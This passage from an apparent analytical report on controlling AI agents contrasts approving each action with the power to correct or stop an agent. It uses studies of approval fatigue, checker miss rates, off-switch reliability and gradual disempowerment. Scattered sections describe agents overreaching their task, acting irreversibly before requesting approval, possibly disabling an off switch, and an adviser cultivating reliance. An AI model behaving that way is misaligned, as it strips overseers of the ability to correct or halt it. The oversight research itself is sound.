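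A rule can also permit every step of a harmful sequence. If payments above $10,000 need approval, the supplier agent could pay a fraudulent invoice for $36,000 in four instalments of $9,000, and each payment would comply. The company would control the size of each payment, but no person or rule would control the total. The company could add a daily limit for each supplier, which would treat the four payments as one operation.

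Leaks of information are harder to stop in this way, because reading a customer file and sending an email are both ordinary acts. Some of the systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed label data as private or public and check where it goes, so nobody has to foresee the particular sequence of steps, only which data must stay private. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a different remedy, an automatic checker that treats a chain of linked commands as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the checker examines the script's contents. A person who approves the same steps an hour apart is unlikely to connect them.

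### How people approve requests in practice

Anthropic found that Claude Code users rarely refuse a permission request but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they are willing to say no. Plans probably need changing more often than routine commands need blocking, but they are also easier to judge.

Developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's experiment with planted commands suggests. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests, allowing more than one answer. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Those are the right requests to check closely, but in the experiment people stopped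 only about 17% of the planted commands even early in a session. Developers are probably less vigilant than the survey suggests, though perhaps more vigilant than people were in the experiment.

Developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Respondents who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and were no more likely to use other safeguards. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

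Many people stop approving each operation. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system), and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

The control that remains is mostly interruption and correction. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something had failed. These are active users, but most of their influence comes after the agent has acted. Users also seem to step in mainly to get better work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervened because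 the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

The most encouraging result for approval comes from people outside the software industry. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven. The conditions were favourable, since the requests were in plain language and the whole study took about 11 minutes. More than a third of the requests were also out of bounds, which gave people a reason to stay alert that a developer lacks when one dangerous command appears among a hundred harmless ones.

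Another group in Yan's study could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent made a request. When the agent asked to take out-of-bounds actions, they approved two-thirds of them. Of the 148 out-of-bounds actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. One of the seven actions was adding $12 of travel insurance to a trip, and some participants may have wanted it. If they understood the request and could have refused it, they had operation-level control, whether or not the purchase was part of the task. Yan's figures therefore show that approval does not keep an agent within its original task, which is a separate problem from people approving without thought. Participants in every group reported a high sense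 of control, even though the groups differed considerably in how much overreach they blocked.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without examining it. It is easy to confuse with approval fatigue, which comes from seeing too many requests and might ease after a break. A reviewer who trusts the machine might approve even the first request of the day without checking it.

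Anthropic's experiment probably shows both. Refusals fell as sessions went on, which looks like fatigue. But fatigue does not easily explain why people missed most of the dangerous commands near the start. Trust in the agent or indifference in a test environment might explain it.

Earlier research also points to misplaced trust. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe it was secure. They also cite findings that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else, as developers usually are after delegating one task to work on another.

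Good performance can make the problem worse. Wang and colleagues cite the death of a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. One crash proves little about drivers in general. But if trust grows with each uneventful trip, a more reliable agent will get less scrutiny, and its mistakes, though rarer, may be more likely to go unnoticed.

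Telling people about the danger does not seem to be enough to make them review actions closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might increase both how many incidents they hear about and how freely they approve actions. A survey cannot establish causes, so this result does not show that awareness makes people careless.

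An organisation can test whether its reviewers really check what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject an agent's proposals. It also recommends planting incorrect proposals to see whether reviewers notice them, with safeguards to stop those proposals from taking effect. If reviewers approve proposals without really checking them, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the organisation's policy specifies.

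### Leaving approval to software

Anthropic responded to careless approval by handing most approval decisions to an automatic checker, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans in August 2026. This preserves operation-level control when the checker applies a rule that settles the case, such as a ban on sending passwords outside the company, because the controller still determines the outcome. Often, though, the checker is an AI model that judges whether an action fits what the user asked for, and the outcome then depends on the model's interpretation.

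That interpretation can be wrong. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, Anthropic's checker let 17% through. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but treated something the user had said as broader permission than it was. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against using the checker in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

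*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checkers in three widely used coding agents and found that they wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of actions outside the scope of the user's request. Much of the problem was that users had not specified what the agent was allowed to do. Adding the missing rules reduced the error rate on 132 out-of-scope actions from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. If the supplier company writes down whom the agent may pay, from which account and on what evidence, a checker can enforce those rules instead of guessing what the company would have allowed under an instruction like "deal with the invoices".

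## Controlling the system in general

Written rules cover only the cases their writers foresaw. In other cases, a company that doesn't approve each step relies on having given its agent sensible aims and on being able to step in when something goes wrong. A controller has general control of a system if it sets the system's aims and limits and would succeed soon enough to make a difference if it tried to correct, stop or replace the system.

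General control is the power to correct or stop a system, whether or not anyone uses it. A company could run its supplier agent for five years without changing or stopping it and still have general control throughout. But if nobody tested the off switch in that time, the switch could be broken and the company could lack general control without knowing it. A switch that works in a drill is also not enough if the agent would disable it when someone tried to use it in a real situation.

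If a company can stop its agent but not correct it, it can respond to a small fault only by shutting the whole agent down. A company that can rewrite the agent's instructions but cannot halt it quickly must tolerate the fault until the new instructions work. Anyone who claims general control should therefore specify which of these powers they have and how fast they work.

### Having control and using it

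Shepherd, in *The Contours of Control*, distinguishes exercising control from possessing it. In one example, a hopeless baseball player named Frankie shuts his eyes, swings and hits a home run. Frankie did what he intended, but by luck. To find out how much control he has, we would need to vary the circumstances slightly, with the ball coming in a little faster or an inch higher, and count how often he succeeds, which would be almost never.

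Shepherd accordingly measures a person's control over an outcome by a success rate, the share of their attempts that would succeed across a large, well-chosen set of possible circumstances. A darts player who would hit the bullseye in 11 of 100 attempts has control to degree 0.11 over hitting it. The same player might land within an inch of the bullseye 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so the degree of control depends on how exact the result must be. Likewise, an off switch might halt an agent within an hour in 99 of 100 attempts, but within ten seconds in only 40. Even the lower figure overstates the control the switch gives over an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds.

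The measure also depends on which circumstances go into the set. Shepherd calls control "narrow" when the surroundings stay the same and "wide" when they vary. An amateur darts player may throw well in his own pub with his own darts, but badly anywhere else. Control is "cold" when nothing tempts or frightens the person away from what they intend, and "hot" when something does. For example, a basketball player who normally makes 91% of his free throws may miss the one that decides the game.

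A company that tests its off switch on a quiet Sunday learns about its narrow, cold control, but little about whether staff could stop the agent on the last day of the quarter, when the bank's systems are overloaded and bonuses depend on the payments going out. Shepherd requires the set of circumstances to be large and informative, but he leaves much to the judgement of whoever chooses it, so a company could get a high score by choosing easy tests. He also doubts that "total" control refers to anything precise, which is a good reason to distrust an unqualified claim that a company controls its agent.

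A person exercises control only if the intended result comes about in the way that their successes normally do. If a manager presses the off switch and the agent stops only because the power happened to fail at that moment, the manager has not exercised control, and the company should not record the test as a success.

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2024) distinguishes active control from "virtual or standby" control. Under active control, the controller obstructs an option in advance or would obstruct it if the person chose it. Pettit illustrates standby control with a person who can go through any of several open doors while a doorkeeper stands by, able to shut them at will. The doorkeeper does nothing, but the person gets through only because the doorkeeper allows it. A company that watches its agent work and could halt it at any time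 has standby control in roughly this sense.

Pettit writes about freedom between people, and he regards this kind of power as an evil even when its holder is kind. *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (Pettit, 2019) argues that a benevolent despot's subjects are not free, because they depend on the despot's goodwill lasting. Making the despot reliably virtuous would not solve the problem, since even a virtuous ruler can become corrupt or have a weak moment. People who want to keep AI under control want to hold this kind of power themselves, so they do not object to it. But the argument about the despot should worry them, because a company that could not stop its agent would depend on the agent's continued good behaviour, however good that behaviour had been so far.

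Standby control also requires knowledge. Pettit holds in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that someone who doesn't know they have the means to interfere is, strictly speaking, unable to. If a contractor installed an emergency cut-off for the supplier agent and then left, and nobody still at the company knows about it, the company lacks the power to stop the agent even though it has the equipment.

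### Control as getting what one wants

Knowing that a switch exists doesn't help someone who never learns that it is time to use it. Chin and colleagues address this problem by defining control in terms of results, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be certain to happen anyway. For example, wanting the sun to rise doesn't give anyone control over the sunrise. Nobody can control winning a fair lottery either, because nobody can win one reliably.

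Their definition has four requirements. The first is the ability to set goals and change them later. The supplier company might tell its agent to pay early and collect discounts, then run short of cash and want bills paid as late as the contracts allow. If the company could not make that change, it would have lost some control, even though the agent was following the original instruction perfectly.

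It also needs a working control loop, which consists of repeatedly sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening. The loop fails if nobody sees the payments or nobody can block them. It can also fail at the deciding step, because whoever decides must have a good enough model of what they are acting on. For example, a manager may make matters worse by halting the agent halfway through a batch without realising that this leaves some payments unrecorded.

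Requisite variety, an idea that Chin and colleagues take from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, means having enough possible responses to meet the disturbances that arise. A heating system too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does even a powerful one if its thermostat takes a reading only once a year. A company has little variety if it can respond to problems with its agent only by switching the agent off. Switching it off is a suitable response to a fraud in progress, but a poor one if the agent is occasionally rude to suppliers.

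Finally, the goals of the parts must agree well enough with those of the whole. In Chin and colleagues' example, a delivery company sets the routes and delivery times, and its drivers decide how to drive the trucks and unload the parcels. It doesn't matter to the company if a driver is learning the guitar at weekends, but it does matter if the driver wants to skip stops. Parts can also conflict with each other. If the supplier company ran one agent to get goods delivered as fast as possible and another to hold on to cash, the second might delay payments that the first had promised.

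This definition concerns control of outcomes, which is different from control of a machine. Chin and colleagues explicitly say that people could keep control of what they care about without direct control over AI systems. If the supplier company can pay its bills by hand whenever the agent fails, it keeps control of its payments even if it has no control over the agent. It could also have complete control over the agent and still fail to pay its suppliers because its bank had collapsed.

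The definition comes much closer to general control when the goal is that the agent should keep to the company's aims and limits. But general control requires only that an attempt to intervene would succeed, so a company could have it while unaware of every reason to intervene. Chin and colleagues would deny that this company is in control, because its loop has no sensing. It seems better to keep the two concepts separate, since poor information and an inability to intervene need different remedies. Still, their list is a useful account of what makes general control worth having.

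A weakness of the definition is that an organisation can nominally regain control by lowering its goals. If the supplier company stopped trying to pay accurately and aimed only to pay most suppliers eventually, it would probably achieve its goals again. Chin and colleagues count replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a way of losing control, but they don't offer a general test of which goals are productive, and they deliberately leave the meaning of "reliably" to be settled case by case.

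### Accounts between the two notions

Roman Yampolskiy's four types of control seem at first to run from operation-level control to general control. He illustrated them with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under intention-based control, the car guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for an order. It takes the passenger to a gym because it believes a workout would do them good.

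Explicit control amounts to operation-level control, but delegated control is not necessarily general control. General control depends on whether the car would obey if the passenger told it to turn round. The four types don't settle this, because they describe how much the car interprets for itself. A passenger with a working override has general control even if the car interprets a great deal, while a passenger without one lacks it, like the subject of a benevolent despot.

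The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose 2022 argument Chin and colleagues summarise, treats control as having several dimensions, including how direct and how robust it is. Approving a payment is fairly direct control, while setting a policy that shapes thousands of payments is indirect. Direct control is fragile when people give approvals carelessly, whereas a policy can be robust despite being indirect if it holds up in unexpected conditions, much like Shepherd's wide control. The distinction between operation-level and general control therefore captures only part of how arrangements for control differ.

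Nyholm also disputes that more control is always better. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people, as in slavery, is not, and some forms of control over AI might also be bad. Whether control could ever wrong an AI system depends on what the system is, and the answer would not affect whether someone has control of it.

In a 2018 paper, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed another account, which sets two conditions for "meaningful human control" over autonomous systems. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. Under "tracing", at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and recognise that they are answerable for its effects. The supplier agent would meet the tracking condition, in one respect, if it stopped paying a firm that had come under sanctions. The company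 would meet the tracing condition if its finance manager knew the agent's abilities and weaknesses and accepted responsibility for using it.

Neither tracking nor tracing requires a person to decide each operation, so the account is closer to general control. But a system could respond to all the right reasons today, with a well-informed person answerable for it, and still be impossible to stop if it began to respond to the wrong ones. A company could also have an excellent off switch and nobody who understood the agent. Tracking and tracing are better suited to explaining why a person can fairly answer for what a system does, and general control to showing whether anyone could change it.

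### The case for general control

Speed is the most practical reason to prefer general control. A person who must approve each operation has to keep pace with the agent, and the work grows with every operation. Setting aims and limits takes about as much work for ten thousand payments as for a hundred, though watching the results takes more. Chin and colleagues compare the person in general control to a herder who, with the help of a dog, controls where a flock goes without directing every sheep.

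Deciding more of the details can even leave a controller with less control of the result. When a road closes, a delivery driver with some discretion can find another way, while a driver who must follow the prescribed route is stuck. But the company can't give its drivers unlimited discretion, because they might use it for their own purposes. Chin and colleagues regard this as a trade-off, since restrictions keep the parts of a system working towards the company's goals but leave each part with fewer ways to cope with surprises. They cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who argues that more control in some areas tends to come with less in others. If so, a company should ask what its agent will no longer be able to handle before adding approvals.

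People already run most large undertakings through general control. In Pettit's account of democracy, citizens control the state by imposing terms on how it uses its power, through elections, courts, independent audits and public protest. They don't control it by consenting to each law, which would give everyone a veto, or by commanding it as a single body, since the outvoted minority would not share in the command. Pettit thinks the state as a whole can remain under its citizens' control even if an official sometimes breaks those terms, as long as the breaches are isolated and preferably open to remedy.

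This comparison supports general control only up to a point. Organisations influence their staff partly through pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal, and it is far from clear that these have any counterpart for an AI agent. But a company can rewrite an agent's instructions in a minute and give a thousand copies the same correction, which no employer can do with people. The comparison does show that an organisation can have control without deciding every detail. A company has to test whether it has this kind of control over a particular agent.

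The last argument concerns mistakes by the controller. If a manager wrongly believes that a fraudulent supplier is genuine and approves each invoice separately, they will repeat the mistake every time. Someone has to be able to notice the pattern and change the policy. Chin and colleagues make a similar point about democracies, which need ways to correct themselves and could lose that ability if elections were too infrequent. A company that reviewed its agent's aims only once every three years would also have trouble correcting its mistakes.

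Pettit rejects the idea of a robot that governs by doing everything citizens might wish. He argues, among other things, that no such robot could keep the law up to date as technology, culture and people's interests changed. That claim is harder to defend now than it was in 2019. But he adds that even if a robot could do this, there would still be an issue about how to establish its rule. This problem remains however capable the robot is. It applies equally to AI agents, because someone has to be in a position to say that an agent is doing the wrong work, even if it is better than its controllers at most of the work.

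### An off switch that costs too much to use

Suppose the supplier company has dismissed its accounts staff after two good years with its agent. The off switch works, but if anyone uses it, no supplier will get paid for a month and the company may not survive. Does the company still have general control?

Read literally, the definition seems too easy to satisfy, because it implies that the company controls its agent just because the agent would stop if the company chose to stop it. Pettit holds that an official has a power to interfere at will only if neither interfering nor holding back would have significant bad consequences for the official. A judge who would lose office by refusing to apply a law is not really free to refuse. By that standard, a company that would go bankrupt by stopping its agent is not free to stop it. Chin and colleagues reach a similar result by distinguishing what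 a system can do from what it will do. For example, a boiler that could heat the house in a blizzard is no use if it is configured never to run at full power.

Whether a company has general control should depend on what is going wrong as well as on how disruptive it would be to intervene. The company would presumably accept a month of unpaid bills to prevent the theft of its entire balance, but not to prevent a few duplicate payments. We should therefore say that it has general control with respect to theft but not duplicates, unless it has a less disruptive way to correct the agent. It can extend its control by making intervention less disruptive, for example by keeping two people who know how to pay invoices by hand, or by adding a switch that halts new payments and leaves everything else running.

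Being reluctant to stop a system is also different from facing serious losses by stopping it. A director who could stop the agent with little loss, but doesn't want to admit that buying it was a mistake, has general control and is failing to use it.

### A system that runs only on its developer's computers

Many AI agents depend on a model that runs only on its developer's computers. The developer could stop such an agent by cutting off access to the model, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the developer controls whatever the agent does.

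Dependence lets the developer stop the agent, as long as the agent cannot move elsewhere, but it doesn't give the developer the rest of general control. The supplier company wrote this agent's instructions and chose its tools, and the developer may know nothing about either. To stop this one agent, the developer would have to identify it among a very large number of others. If the developer couldn't, it would have to cut off every customer at once, which brings back the problem of cost. The International Court of Justice likewise treated the contras' dependence on American aid as only potential control.

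The company's dependence on the developer's model is more of a threat than a help. The company can disconnect the agent from company accounts, but if the developer replaces the model, the agent's behaviour may change even though nobody at the company has changed an instruction. Limits the company had tested might then no longer work in the same way. The developer may be able to stop an agent, and the company to direct it, without either having general control alone.

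### A weapon that nobody can recall

Suppose a navy launches a drone with no radio link, because an enemy could jam one. For twenty minutes, the drone will search a single stretch of open sea and attack only vessels that match one type of warship. Wood (2026) counts a weapon that people have limited this tightly beforehand as controlled, even though they cannot recall it after launch.

There are good reasons for this view. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and few people would say that gunners have no control over their guns. Pettit gives an everyday example that supports the same point. To stop yourself from taking expensive weekend trips, you give a friend your passport and say that you may have it back only at a week's notice. On Friday you ask for it and your friend refuses. Nothing you say will get the passport back before the week is up, but Pettit thinks that your friend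 is not dominating you, because the refusal follows terms that you set.

Setting terms in advance works only as long as the terms fit the circumstances. If the two sides agree to a ceasefire in the fifth minute, or a warship's crew surrenders, the drone will attack anyway, so it fails the tracking condition in cases nobody provided for. A shorter search and an emptier sea make such cases less likely. A sea mine confined to a small area but active for ten years is much harder to justify, because its makers would have to foresee a decade of changes.

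During those twenty minutes, the navy does not have general control of the drone, since it cannot correct, stop or replace it. If only one ship in the area could match, the navy has something close to operation-level control of the attack, because a rule it set and enforced determines the target. If five ships could match, the drone picks among them, and the navy has decided only the range of possible targets. The navy keeps general control of its drones as a fleet, because it can tighten the limits for the next launch or stop launching them. Wood's verdict is therefore reasonable as a judgement about how people used the weapon, but it is no reason to think that anyone could intervene once the drone was in the air.

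## Whether either kind of control guarantees the other

Even in law, a state that passes the stricter test of control seems certain to pass the broader one only if the stricter test includes the broader one. Some lawyers hold that passing the first always means passing the second. Mukherjee, in *Russian Control?*, a commentary on the 2008 war in Georgia, writes that a state with effective control (the stricter test) "naturally" has overall control (the broader one) too, though not the other way round. This follows from Mukherjee's version of the stricter test, which requires a state to finance the group, coordinate or supervise its activities, and give specific instructions for the unlawful acts. But suppose a government that has never dealt with a militia hires it to blow up one bridge, chooses the method and directs the attack. The government controls that operation but has no part in planning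 the rest of the militia's war.

The equivalent claim for AI is that anyone with operation-level control of a system must also have general control of it. To give this claim its best chance, suppose that the controller decides on every operation, and not just on one class of them. The argument would then be:

1. The controller decides whether each operation happens.
2. A system's conduct is just its operations taken together, so whoever decides each operation decides the conduct as a whole.
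3. Whoever decides a system's conduct as a whole can correct, stop or replace the system.

All of this is true of simple tools. A crane driver who decides each movement of a crane can stop it by not moving it, and correct it by moving it differently. An AI agent is different because it chooses what to propose. If the supplier company has to approve everything its agent does, it can stop the agent by refusing everything, so the argument holds for stopping. But if the agent keeps drafting payments to the wrong firms, refusing them does not get the right firms paid. To correct the agent, someone has to be able to change its instructions, tools or model, and the right to refuse payments does not give the company that ability.

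The premise that the controller decides each operation can also fail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, for instance, that an agent may ask for approval only after doing something irreversible. But the weakest premise is that whoever controls each operation also controls the whole.

### Harmless steps and harmful totals

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) describes a company with six factories, each of which dumps a portion of pollutant into one of three lakes. One portion does a lake no harm, but too many in the same lake kill the fish. A manager who judged each dumping separately could approve all of them and still let the fish die, just as the supplier company could pay a large fraudulent invoice in small instalments. The paper proposes dividing the choices among several AI agents so that at least two are responsible whenever fish die.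 That should help only if at least one agent keeps track of what has gone into each lake.

The company with the factories knows what to count. A total that nobody has thought to measure, such as how dependent people have become on a system, is harder to control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI that can only give advice. Oberman argues that being free to ignore the advice in any single exchange does not guarantee a person's safety over the whole relationship.

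In the model, ε is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message it changes as follows:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose each message closes 5% of the remaining gap to full reliance and nothing fades. Someone who starts by ignoring the advice will follow it more than half the time after 14 messages and about 90% of the time after 45, although no single message makes much difference.

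Comparing each message with the person's own plan would not reveal the problem, because a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway. A low limit on influence at each step also guarantees little over a long period. Oberman's worst-case bound on the total loss is ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the limit on influence at each step and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If γ is 0.99 and each step is worth at most 1, the most anyone could lose is 100. When ε is 1%, the bound is 0.01 × 10,000, which is also 100, so it does not rule out losing everything.

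Wiping the adviser's memory often enough does help in this model. In Oberman's worked example, an adviser rewarded for approval has an incentive to cultivate reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds, but not in sessions of fifteen. Shortening the sessions requires general control because it is a decision about how to set up the system. Approving or rejecting individual messages would not have the same effect.

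Oberman calls the model's rule for how reliance grows a caricature. The model also leaves out people who use advice to make a different plan, such as a driver who is told to turn left, guesses that there is traffic ahead and picks another road. The model therefore shows that individually safe steps can lead to an unsafe relationship, but not how often people lose their independence this way.

Approving an agent's work may also make people worse at judging it, because they stop practising the skills they need. A clerk who has approved the supplier agent's payments for three years may no longer know what a normal month's payments look like. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that newcomers may never acquire those skills. They also describe a feedback loop in which careless approvals, used to train the next version of an agent, could teach it that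 bad conduct is acceptable. They are arguing for a position, and much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation, but the mechanism is plausible.

### When nobody can afford to refuse

The argument also assumes that the controller remains free to refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose this freedom without any AI system seizing power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. A government that depends on taxes needs productive citizens, whereas governments funded by oil revenue tend to be less responsive to theirs. If AI does most of the work, institutions will have less reason to serve people.

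Competition drives the process, because a firm that supervises its AI closely is slower than a rival that does not, and must either loosen its supervision or lose business. Suppose a company's competitors let their AI agents agree prices with a supplier within seconds. The company could still refuse any deal, but by the time a manager had read the terms, the supplier would have sold to someone else. No company can remove this pressure on its own.

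Kulveit and colleagues add that the obvious remedies may shift the problem elsewhere. If governments tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them. This could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

People can delegate decisions without losing general control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules. Permanent disempowerment requires that people lose their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. In this report's terms, they would have lost general control, even if someone still signed every document.

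Tom Davidson disputes much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that even if nobody earned wages, people would still own capital and could have AI invest it for them. Leaders with truthful AI advisers would see the danger coming, and because there are few leading states and companies, they could probably agree to prevent it. People would also have time to respond, since the problem would be gradual. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the scenario either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power rather than everyone losing it. He adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could give people more effective control over their situation.

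Kulveit replied, in *Also very rough response*, that formal power does not always remain real power. British officials still collect customs in the king's name, but the king now has almost no say in what they collect or how it is spent, although he once had a large say in both. Another participant objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded one and overthrew another, and the American colonies rebelled against a third. The objection seriously weakens the comparison as an account of how people lose power, but it does not affect the point that a person can go on approving everything after losing the ability to refuse.

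Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process, such as political conflict and organised resistance. This is a good reason to doubt the forecast, since people who are losing their livelihoods are unlikely to accept the loss calmly.

However, the forecast only has to be possible to show that operation-level control does not guarantee general control. Neither Davidson nor Jedlička rules out a situation in which someone keeps the right to approve each step but the consequences of refusing are too severe to accept. Davidson's alternative, in which a small group keeps its power, would still leave the public without general control.

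### Stopping a system too late

General control doesn't guarantee operation-level control, because by definition it leaves individual operations undecided. It may not even prevent serious harm, which is usually all that people who rely on an off switch hope for. An agent can wipe a database in seconds, and stopping it afterwards doesn't bring back the data. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that an emergency switch requires someone to specify in advance which events should trigger it, which may be impossible for agents that take consequential and irreversible actions. A person can press a stop button without a list of triggers, but they still have to recognise that something is wrong.

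General control can be used to gain operation-level control. A company that can change how its agent is set up can require approval for every payment starting tomorrow, though the new rule won't affect today's payments. A clerk who can only refuse payments has no similar way to gain general control. This is nearly the reverse of what the lawyers' claim suggests.

General control can survive some failed operations but not an unlimited number. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with the *Titanic*. If the iceberg had opened four of the ship's watertight compartments, the crew would have lost control of those four, but the ship would have stayed afloat and probably reached New York. The iceberg opened five, and the ship sank. Similarly, the supplier company can absorb a few fraudulent payments and repair its agent, but if it loses enough money, it will go bankrupt before the repair is finished.

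The compartments were separate, but one iceberg opened all five. Chin and colleagues make the same point about a delivery company, which can replace one truck that crashes but may be unable to deliver anything if an earthquake stops most of its drivers at once. The number of failures a system can survive is therefore not very reassuring unless we also know whether a single cause could produce them all. Chin and colleagues add that with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably still have reached New York, though late and cold. A company that can pay its suppliers by hand has a similar fallback.

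### Ten harmful operations a day

Much depends on the type of harm. Suppose a fault makes a fleet of AI agents attempt ten harmful operations a day, at random times.

Suppose two companies each run a fleet of AI agents with a fault that makes them attempt about 10 harmful operations a day. At the first company, software checks every operation and misses 1% of the harmful ones, but nobody can stop or repair the agents, or set the software to refuse everything. On average, 0.1 harmful operations a day get through, which is about 36 a year for as long as the fleet runs. The second company doesn't check operations, but its staff can stop the agents. They notice the fault after six hours, stop the agents 30 minutes later and repair them before restarting. About 2.7 harmful operations happen before the agents are stopped, and none happen after that.

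The checked fleet's total harm is lower for the first 27 days and higher after that. The totals are equal when the elapsed time equals the stoppable fleet's response time divided by the checker's miss rate, which here is 6.5 hours ÷ 0.01, or 650 hours. The number of attempts per day cancels out, so it doesn't affect the break-even point.

Comparing totals makes sense if each harm is small and the company can pay for it. If a single harmful operation would be a catastrophe, the chance of at least one matters more. When harmful operations occur independently at random and we expect *n* of them, that chance is 1 − e⁻ⁿ. In the first six and a half hours, it is about 3% for the checked fleet and 93% for the stoppable one. To match the checked fleet's 3%, the other company's staff would have to notice the fault and stop the agents in less than four minutes.

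However, the checked fleet's risk keeps growing, with the chance of a catastrophe reaching 50% after a week and 93% after 27 days. Within a year, a catastrophe is almost certain. Checking gives the company more time, but this helps only if someone uses it to find a way to stop the fleet. If the company could also stop and repair the fleet after six and a half hours, the risk from this fault would stop growing at about 3%.

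A 1% miss rate is also optimistic, since Anthropic's automatic checker missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the company's experiment. At that rate, 1.1 harmful operations a day would get through, and within three days the checked fleet would have done more harm than the stoppable one.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that approval fatigue can raise human checkers' miss rate, so a guard program that refers five hundred actions a day to a person may be less safe than one that refers five. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a miss. When several people labelled the same 125 actions by risk, their agreement was only moderate.

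The most doubtful assumption is that the misses are independent. Suppose the checker cannot recognise this kind of fault at all, perhaps because it runs on the same model as the agents. All ten harmful operations a day then get through, or 3,650 a year. The chance of a catastrophe in the first six and a half hours is 93%, the same as with no checks. The stoppable fleet still lets through a total of 2.7 harmful operations, as long as its staff do not depend on a similar checker to notice the fault. If they do, noticing it could take six months instead of six hours.

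A checker with such a blind spot could still have a true miss rate of 1%, for example if there were a hundred equally common kinds of fault and it always caught ninety-nine of them but never the other. A company that didn't know which fault it would get would have only about a 1% chance of a catastrophe during the year, compared with near certainty if the misses were independent. But a company that did get the hundredth fault couldn't stop the harm, and its records would show only operations that passed the check. If many companies used the same agents and the same checker, the fault could hit all of them at once.

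### Which kind matters more

Operation-level control matters more as harm becomes harder to reverse, because stopping and repairing the agents cannot undo what they have already done. General control is still necessary, because even a good checker misses some harmful actions, and the risk accumulates for as long as the faulty agents run.

The same is true as harm happens faster. If the faulty fleet made all ten harmful attempts in its first minute, the checker with a 1% miss rate would let through 0.1 of them on average. The staff of the stoppable fleet would be too late to stop any of them, so only enforced rules could provide control at that speed.

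General control matters more as failures become more correlated. A second checker with the same blind spot misses the same failures as the first, but shutting down the fleet ends the harm even if nobody yet understands the cause.

Neither a checker nor an off switch is enough when harm is irreversible, fast and correlated. The best protection in that case is a limit that works even if nobody recognises the fault. For example, the supplier company could keep only a week's worth of money in the account its agent can reach, and store its backups where the agent has no access. These limits are operation-level control, because they block certain operations whatever the agent is trying to do. But the company needs general control to set them and to change them when they turn out to be wrong.

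*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. This is sensible for reversible operations. It is riskier for irreversible ones, because an agent can work well for a year without encountering a kind of fault that its checker cannot detect.

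## Corrigibility as a form of general control

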